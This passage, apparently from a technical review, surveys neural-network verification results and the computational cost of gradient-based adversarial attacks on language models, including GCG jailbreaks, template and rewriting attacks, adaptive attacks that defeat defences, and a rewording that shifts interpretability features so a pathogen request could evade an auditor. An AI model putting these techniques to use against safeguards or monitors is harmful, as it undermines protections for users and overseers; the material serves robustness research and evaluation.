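| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

The loss of accuracy is negligible for digits. On CIFAR-10 it is 12 points for changes of two brightness steps (2/255) and 37 points for changes of eight, which a person would barely notice. At 2/255 the certified network withstood attack on 67.69 per cent of images, and the verifier could prove robustness for all but 3 points of that share. A network trained on adversarial examples had an accuracy of 88.67 per cent and withstood attack on 72.41 per cent of images. It may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. An owner who needs proofs therefore has to accept the less accurate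 network and plan for this before training.

Part of the reported loss of accuracy reflects poor tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy that each method could reach, and often beat the published results. They also found that recent methods had advanced less than their inventors claimed, especially for larger changes to the image. Complete verification took too much computation to run for every setting, so the search used faster, incomplete bounds instead. Melis and colleagues trained the certified network to imitate one trained on adversarial examples. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over a related way of imitating such a network, and added little more than the computation of one forward pass to each training step. Even so, Kaulen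 and colleagues describe certified networks as generally far worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones.

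## What verifiers have proved: competition results and transformers

Since 2020, developers of verification programs have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In July 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving safety in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. None was a language model, and the transformers that took a whole image as input had only about 70,000 parameters.

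### The 2026 competition

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run every program on equally priced rented Amazon servers, and each team chooses between machines with a graphics processor and one with 64 processor cores instead. The time limits within a benchmark (a set of related problems) should add up to at most six hours, but two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The average limit was 141 seconds per problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 and no answer scores zero, so guessing raises a program's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

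| Program | Problems solved | Proofs of safety | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, for comparison. It runs a gradient attack, then computes linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Most of the violations in these problems are therefore easy to find, but most of the proofs need more than simple bounds. Part of the gap exists because the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that simple bounds could already prove.

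Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck uses the same family of methods as the winner, which builds on years of published research, and it solved 56 fewer problems.

The competition also showed that early proof attempts on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks sometimes failed because of the methods and hardware of 2017, not because the networks are extremely hard to verify. Katz and colleagues' 2017 program took from seconds to days on its ten properties and sometimes ran out of time. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 of the resulting problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

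Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. Four programs solved all 100 problems. Ordinary SAT solvers solve random formulas of this size easily, so the result does not show how verifiers would perform on larger formulas.

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, 16 of them in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 main-track problems, 1,493 of them by proof, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks, so the rise from 2,575 to 3,164 problems solved doesn't measure progress.

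### Why the number of parameters misleads

In 2026, PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved none of the 68 true properties of a drone controller with 275 parameters. The time limit was about 27 seconds for the controller problems and 20 minutes for VGG-16, but this difference is unlikely to explain why PyRAT did so much worse on the smaller network.

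| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
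| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators with a discriminator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values in the image. The first layer processes the image in windows of three by three pixels, so one pixel falls inside nine windows. With 64 units for each window position, at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs can change state, and the verifier can treat the rest as constants. The affected area grows in later layers, but a small change to one pixel still leaves most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive. Such a proof applies to a large network but covers a very small set of inputs.

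Networks with few inputs are also easier to verify, because splitting the input ranges produces a manageable number of cases. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but each has only two inputs. The drone controller has only six inputs, but its specification covers a ring of possible flight states rather than the neighbourhood of one example.

The number of undecided ReLUs matters even when the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. The developers of a benchmark called ReLUSplitter rewrite networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided units. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so its output is simply z. But the same value is also

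$$z = 2 + \max(0,\,z-2) - \max(0,\,2-z),$$

which contains two undecided ReLUs. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation now allows this expression to reach 2.5, and the verifier may have to split cases to recover what was obvious before. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, a mixture of original and rewritten networks, but PyRAT solved only 94.

Certified training reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. Before the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six networks he had trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 2,994 remained unsolved, and those alone took about 35 days of computing. For one CIFAR-10 network, widening the layers raised ordinary accuracy from 83.54 to 85.37 per cent but more than doubled the share of timeouts, from 6.58 to 14.33 per cent. The share of images with proven robustness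 fell from 66.04 to 60.28 per cent. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems Kaulen had selected from this set to cover a range of difficulty.

### When a proof is only as good as the program

The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems in advance. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the other program loses points. A program therefore loses no points for a false claim of safety unless another program finds the violation.

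SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "safe" if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has seen. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 the organisers nevertheless counted 1,122 of them as correct under their strict scoring rule, more than the number of correct proofs by PyRAT, which uses sound bounds. Under a second rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by at most a millionth, the count fell to 740.

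The organisers used two scoring rules in 2025 because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add a layer's terms in different orders, and the resulting difference can decide whether an input near the boundary of a specification counts as a violation.

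If a small tolerance is allowed, one program can correctly prove safety while another receives credit for a counterexample. For example, if the specification forbids outputs above 0.5, an input with output 0.4999999 satisfies it, but with a tolerance of one millionth, it counts as a violation. In 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to meet the input conditions exactly and tested them with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. A counterexample that missed an output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could not make another program's proof count as wrong.

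The fixed software makes scores reproducible, but it rounds, so a proof about exact numbers may still not hold for the program that is actually run. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

It would be more reliable to have each verifier output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. The organisers name this as a long-term goal. It would take more computation, because proofs that involve many case splits can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shortens proofs by removing facts that the verifier derived but didn't need. Its best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while adding 7 to 20 per cent to verification time. If a proof had been checked, it also wouldn't matter whether people or an AI system had written the verifier.

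### Proofs about transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they divide a 32-by-32 image into 4 or 16 patches. The designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The models classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

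Attention is difficult for verifiers because it multiplies unknown quantities together, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies unknowns by fixed weights. Suppose a query q and a key k both lie between −1 and 1 and are always equal. Their product is q², which is never negative, but interval bounds allow it to be −1. Softmax then turns such products into attention weights, and the model multiplies those weights by more unknowns.

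The 200 competition problems allow each pixel value to change by one brightness step. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of them and Vibecheck in 111. The designers had removed images on which an attack succeeded and those that simple linear bounds could prove robust, so these results don't show what share of all images a verifier could certify.

A program called ACT reported all 200 problems safe, which would be a large advance if correct. But almost no known violations remain in this benchmark, so a program that always answered "safe" might also have scored 200. ACT's results on another benchmark give some reason for caution. It answered all 64 safe problems correctly but lost points on 7 of the 8 violations, either by calling them safe or by giving invalid counterexamples. Its transformer result needs support from a test with known violations or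 from proofs that another program can check.

Verifiers have so far certified parts of a language model's computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Researchers often describe an attention head's behaviour based on one input, and this paper tries to prove that such a description still holds when the input changes slightly. For a perturbation size of 0.001, the paper's method certified one attention property in the model's second layer in 47.9 per cent of 480 cases (five text samples, twelve heads and eight positions). CROWN's linear bounds certified 0.2 per cent.

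These proofs cover claims about attention in one of the first layers, not the model's final answer. Even GPT-2 is about 8,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. CROWN gave better results than plain intervals on small models but worse results on GPT-2, so rankings from small benchmarks may be a poor guide to which method will work on large transformers.

Interval bounds also did well in a test of state space models, an alternative to transformers. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested whether a document classifier keeps its answer when synonyms replace words. On models trained with interval bounds, intervals certified 38.5 to 59 per cent of documents, compared with 9 to 48 per cent for CROWN-IBP, a method that adds a linear relaxation. In a separate test on one type of model, moving the changed token from 1 to 1,024 positions away increased the size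 of the change that interval bounds could certify by a median factor of 9.7 to 18. A distant token has less influence on the answer in these models, so the bounds can remain useful on long texts.

### Proofs about interpretable stand-ins

Interpretability researchers often explain a language model through a second network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, tries to reconstruct the numbers at one layer from a small set of active "features", each with a label such as "laboratory cultures of a pathogen". An auditor who reads the labels relies on the second network to match the first. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how well that match holds under small changes in wording.

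They first searched for rewordings that change the active features. For GPT-2's autoencoders, after a single word was replaced with a synonym, about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features remained in the top 20 in the worst layer (an overlap score of 0.27, where 1 means identical sets). After a full paraphrase, about 2 remained (a score of 0.05). In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed its features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense, so an auditor who relied on them could have let the request through.

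Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can be from GPT-2's real values within a region around the sentence. For an early layer, they proved a limit below 1, about as large as the changes that the rewordings cause in the model. Both the proven limit and the largest difference an attack could find rose in later layers, which shows that the autoencoders get worse there and that loose bounds are not the only cause. Training the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since its next-token prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym rewordings.

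Ladner and Althoff applied the verifier to each layer of GPT-2 separately, because current verifiers cannot propagate a set of inputs through the whole model. They ran reworded sentences through GPT-2, recorded the values at each layer, and took the smallest convex region containing them. The proof covers every point in that region, but it does not show that every rewording, or every point in the original input region, produces values inside it.

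Another way to combine interpretability with proof is to use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's accuracy by trying them all and counting the correct answers. This method becomes impractical for longer inputs.

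A shorter proof uses the fact that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. For each possible largest number, a prover can calculate how much attention the other numbers could draw away and how much they could change the output. In one group of proofs, the work grows only with the cube of the number of possible tokens, even if the input gets longer. Such a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs, which is a different property from robustness around one input.

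Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, though a more faithful explanation of the model strengthened them. The main obstacle was small errors with no visible pattern. If an explanation leaves out 100 effects of size 0.01 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a larger model, such errors would accumulate through many layers.

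A follow-up paper, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. This is a modest saving for a tiny network whose task has a complete mathematical description, and nobody has a comparably complete explanation of a large language model.

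### Checking what a model produces

A different proposal avoids most of the computation needed to verify a model's weights by checking its outputs instead. Suppose a language model writes a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The specification could require the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. If the program returns a when a > b and b otherwise, the proof has two short cases. The computation needed to check it depends on the length of the program and its proof, not on whether the model that wrote them has a million parameters or a trillion.

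Such a check covers only one program, so the model's next program needs its own proof. The specification also has to be complete. If it omitted the condition that the result equal a or b, a program that returned |a| + |b| would pass, because that sum is always at least as large as either number.

Until recently, human labour made this approach too expensive for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years, including tool development. AI systems can now write difficult formal proofs themselves, such as Anthropic's computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A much smaller program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof.

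Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader version of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that proves the actions meet the specification according to the world model. The proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. The strongest argument for the approach is that its assumptions are written down, so engineers and regulators can inspect, debate and improve them. This is much harder with a judgement based only on tests that found no failure.

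Some VNN-COMP problems already work this way on a small scale. In one benchmark, a network predicts how to run an electric power grid, and added layers calculate whether its answer would break limits on power flow, voltage and generation. The physics is well understood, so the specification is precise. An operator can check a single answer by putting it into the equations, but a verifier has the harder task of proving that violations stay within a tolerance for every level of demand in a given range. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems.

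The drone benchmark shows a weakness of the same method. Its proofs concern the stability of a controller combined with a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, but the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as it behaves like the approximation.

Critics argue that this gap becomes unmanageable for the most serious dangers. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that people want guarantees about the physical world, which a proof about symbols doesn't provide. For example, proving that no AI-designed DNA sequence could harm anyone would require a detailed model of human biology and accurate data about the people exposed. Nobody has such a model or such data, and better proof-writing software would not supply them.

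Even when a network is easy to verify, it can be hard to specify what to prove. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are meant to recognise questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. Their designers rephrased each sentence, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems of this kind, proving 418 of the boxes safe and finding violations in 662. But a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence and can leave out a rephrasing nobody generated. The proofs also don't cover the separate language model that turns the words into numbers.

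Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that a world model can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that it needs to cover only the task at hand. Their answer is convincing for power grids, chip designs and many programs, where engineers already have usable models. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that can discuss any subject with anyone, because the assistant's effects depend on what people do with its answers.

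Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest learning the world model instead of writing it by hand. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data, track its uncertainty, and estimate the probability that another system's action would cause harm. An operator could block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a chosen limit. This could extend the method to subjects for which no one can write the equations, but the estimates would come from another large neural network. Developers could test the accuracy of those estimates, but to prove it they would face the verification problem again.

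## What gradient-based adversarial testing costs as models grow

Searching for a violation takes far less computation than proving that none exists, and the computation per search step grows only in proportion to the model's size. A long search on a single request to a trillion-parameter language model takes hours of processor time. Deciding what to conclude when the search finds nothing is harder than running it.

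### Following the gradient on an image

Projected gradient descent starts from a permitted input and moves it towards a failure in small steps. For the digit classifier, the tester can define the loss as the score for 7 minus the highest rival score, so that a loss below zero means the classifier has given the wrong answer. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range:

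$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big)$$

Here η is the step size and Π_X is the projection, which replaces a point outside X with the nearest point inside it. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, may change by at most 0.10, and moves up by 0.04 at each step. It goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection reduces to 0.60. After a fixed number of steps, the tester starts again from another random point in X, because a different start may lead to a different result.

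Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. In a network of ordinary layers with N weights, that is about 4N FLOPs, so R restarts of T steps cost

$$R \times T \times 4N.$$

The designers of one verification benchmark removed images with easily found violations by running 100 steps with 1,000 restarts. That is up to 100,000 pairs of passes per image, or fewer if the search succeeds early. It sounds like a lot, but for a network with 100,000 weights it comes to only 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. Even with a billion weights it would be 4 × 10¹⁴, about a second's work for a data-centre graphics processor under good conditions. (Convolutional networks use each weight many times per image, so they need more.)

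### Why text costs more

A tester can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but has to replace a token with a different one from the vocabulary. A gradient describes only very small changes, so the model's response to the replacement may be nothing like what the gradient predicts. Attacks on text therefore use the gradient to list promising replacements, then run the model on each one to see which lowers the loss most.

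Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard method of this kind. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used a version that computes one gradient and tests 128 candidates at each step. A forward pass over L tokens costs 2NL FLOPs, so the candidates cost 128 × 2NL. The authors count the gradient as three more forward passes: two for the backward pass, and one for the extra work of ranking replacements across the vocabulary. One step therefore costs about

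$$(128+3)\times 2N \times L.$$

Per token, a step costs 262N FLOPs, about 65 times as much as a step of projected gradient descent. The candidates account for nearly 98 per cent of this cost. Counting the gradient as two or four forward passes changes the total by only about 1 per cent on large models.

With L = 100, a step takes 26,200N FLOPs. The table shows the results for a 500-step search on one request, assuming a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second.

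| Parameters | FLOPs per step | FLOPs for 500 steps | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 seconds |
| 8 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes |
| 70 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 38 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours |

The last row is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. If a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters used only 50 billion per token, the same search would take about 27 minutes.

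These times are optimistic. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to 10 hours on one graphics processor to attack 200 requests with at most ten steps each. By their formula, the attacks on their largest models ran at little more than 10¹³ FLOPs per second. At that speed, 500 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model would take two to three hours. A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one processor, so the tester would have to spread it over many.

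Longer prompts also require more computation. With 100,000 tokens instead of 100, the trillion-parameter search would take more than a year of processor time if the model had to process the whole prompt again for every candidate. Testers can avoid most of this when they change only tokens at the end, by storing the model's calculations for everything before them and reusing them. This saves little when the changes come at the beginning, because nearly everything has to be recomputed.

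Even so, these attacks take far less compute than training. Attacking 200 requests on the dense trillion-parameter model would take about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Training that model on, say, 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 46,000 times as much.

Going from 8 billion parameters to a trillion multiplies the compute for each search step by 125. In the worst case, just seven more undecided ReLUs multiply the compute for an exact proof by 128. That is why developers can run gradient attacks on models that no verifier can handle. But the factor of 125 is for a single step, and larger models might also need more steps.

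### Measuring success against computation

Testers usually report the attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts, which counts a gradient step the same as a simple rewording. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted FLOPs instead. They attacked ten language models with at most 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 from another, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They compared GCG with two attacks that use less compute. In one, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The other puts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack had at most ten steps, and another language model judged whether the reply was harmful.

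Their main measure is the average computation used per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. The table shows it for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on the larger benchmark, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs).

| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting by a second model | Templates | Gradient success within ten steps | Template success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
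| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack took 2.8 times as much. The ratios on the second benchmark were almost the same, at 19.8 and 2.7. An attacker who wanted to save compute would choose the template attack, and the larger model offered little extra protection against it.

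Most of the 20-fold rise in compute comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each gradient step takes about 15 times as much compute. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from extra steps. The largest model did resist better in one respect, since 27 per cent of requests still failed after ten steps.

The absolute figures need more care, because some are lower than the formula seems to allow. At 7 billion parameters, a full gradient step takes about 183 TFLOPs before judging, so an average of 400 TFLOPs corresponds to about two steps. But for an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, the gradient attack averaged 59 TFLOPs, less than a third of one full step. The template figures also seem too low. With the text lengths given in the paper, judging one reply takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 reported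 for the whole attack on the 7-billion-parameter model. Perhaps some requests succeeded before the attack had run a full step, or perhaps the program counted compute differently from the formula. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable, although judging takes the same compute for every target, which makes the attacks that use little compute look less sensitive to model size than they are.

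Training affected the gradient attack's success as much as model size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model at four stages of its development. After the model had learned from example conversations, the attack succeeded on 31 per cent of requests within ten steps. Two further stages of training raised that to 52 and then 54 per cent. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to resist harmful requests written in ordinary language raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36 to 67 per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between such requests and the odd strings of tokens that gradient attacks produce. The same training reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 98 to 75 per cent.

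Ten steps is a very small budget, a fiftieth of the 500 in the worked example. The paper's finding that an attack never reached 50 per cent applies only to those ten steps.

### Whether defence can keep up

Developers can use the same attacks to make a model more robust. In adversarial training, they attack the current version, train it to give the right answer on the attacked inputs, and repeat. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examines whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have more computing power.

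They mostly tested classifiers, such as spam detectors, because a wrong label is easier to identify than a harmful reply. They built the classifiers from ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and from Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

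Adversarial training worked at every model size. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some not. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from over 90 per cent to below 20 per cent in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

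Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computation attackers would need to keep succeeding on 2 per cent of spam examples as the defender trained for longer. At every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If each doubling by the defender multiplied the attacker's computation by 1.5, for example, ten doublings would multiply the defender's computation by 1,024 and the attacker's by only about 58.

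For the same amount of computation spent on defence, though, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. This hope is reasonable, but it extrapolates a long way from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and one kind of defence. The balance also depends on the number of attacks, because a developer does adversarial training once, while an attacker who optimises each input separately needs more computation for every attack.

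Later work gives this hope some support. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data that Howe and colleagues had released, after publishing the analysis plan in advance. The question was how much computation it takes to bring GCG's success rate on spam below 10 per cent. The answer grew as

$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model's size therefore raised the cost of defence by about half. The original training of these models, which all read the same amount of text, costs twice as much when size doubles. As a share of it, the cost of defence fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for one with 2.6 billion parameters. This is compatible with the finding that larger models use more computation in total, since the defence bill rises but the training bill rises faster.

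The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest in this analysis only five, and they strengthened the attack more gradually for the small models. Canale notes that these differences probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same training schedule, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be useful. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. None of these results covers a chatbot or a model close to a trillion parameters.

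Developers can also spend computation on defence while the model is answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take in both images and text, and found that the extra computation helped most in models that were already robust. It therefore works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement.

### What adversarial training costs

Ordinary training takes 6N FLOPs per token. Training on both the original and an attacked version of each example takes 12N. If making the attacked version takes eight gradient steps at 4N each, that adds 32N, for a total of 44N, more than seven times the compute of ordinary training. Almost three quarters of that total is spent making the attacked versions.

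That estimate assumes an attack that needs only a gradient at each step. Evaluating GCG's 128 candidates would take far more computation. Developers can avoid this by changing the model's internal vectors instead of the tokens, because a vector, like a pixel, can change by a small amount. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack's share at about two thirds for eight such steps.

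They compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that classified film reviews:

| Training method | TFLOPs per training step | GCG success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 97% |
| Attacks on tokens | 3,750 | 58% |
| Attacks on internal vectors | 167 | 2% |
| Cheaper version by He and colleagues | 140 | 15% |

Training against attacks on the internal vectors took less than a twentieth of the computation of token-level training and gave much better protection. More rounds of token-level training might have closed the gap, but would have taken still more computation. The internal-vector method saves computation by training only a tiny fraction of the parameters and by generating the attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed. Removing half the units would save even more, but in a test on a smaller model, training on the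 resulting attacks protected poorly, and GCG succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

Canale found the same weakness in the data from Howe and colleagues. In models trained only against random-token attacks, GCG's success rate never fell below 15 per cent, whatever the model's size or the length of training. A developer who trains against cheaper attacks may get a model that resists only weak ones.

### What a failed attack shows

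A gradient attack may find nothing because the model is safe or because the search got stuck. For example, a network with one input might have a loss with a wide, shallow valley and a narrow, deep one that contains all the violations. Following the gradient leads to the bottom of whichever valley the search starts in. If a tenth of the starting points lead to the deep valley, 50 random restarts will all miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time. But if there are ten inputs, and each has to start in the right tenth of its range, a restart has a one in ten billion chance of success, so 1,000 restarts will almost certainly fail. Real networks don't have such a simple structure, but restarts can be much less effective for the same reason when there are many inputs.

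Some defences hide the gradient without removing the violations. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, even though some images still fool the classifier. A tester who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then check the result on the real classifier. An attack designed for a specific defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

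Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Better general-purpose attacks can also overturn a good result. With a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack, algorithms that AI agents developed in *Claudini* (2026) succeeded on every test case against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist manipulation, while the best earlier algorithms had reached 82 per cent.

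A defence can also fail when the attack changes only slightly. Howe and colleagues trained their models against attacks that add tokens at the end of a text, then tested them with the tokens placed elsewhere. Larger models stayed fairly robust when the tokens came 90 per cent of the way through the text. No model of any size was reliably protected when they came at the beginning, a weakness that testing only the original position would have missed.

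GCG may also be optimizing for the wrong target. It tries to make the reply more likely to open in a particular way, in the hope that harmful content follows. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that GCG mainly makes refusals rarer and doesn't make the model's other replies more harmful. It also found that one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens. Attacks that generated many replies instead of one reached the same success rates with up to 100 times less computation. A tester who uses the whole compute budget on gradient steps and reads only one reply can therefore report a model as safer than it is.

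Gradient attacks also require the model's weights, which outside testers of a closed model usually do not have. They can instead develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by developing attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and applying them to one with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded on 15 per cent of requests in one benchmark and 6 per cent in the other. Each step took about a sixteenth of the computation it would have needed on the larger model, but further steps soon stopped helping. A low success rate in such a test is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who has its weights.

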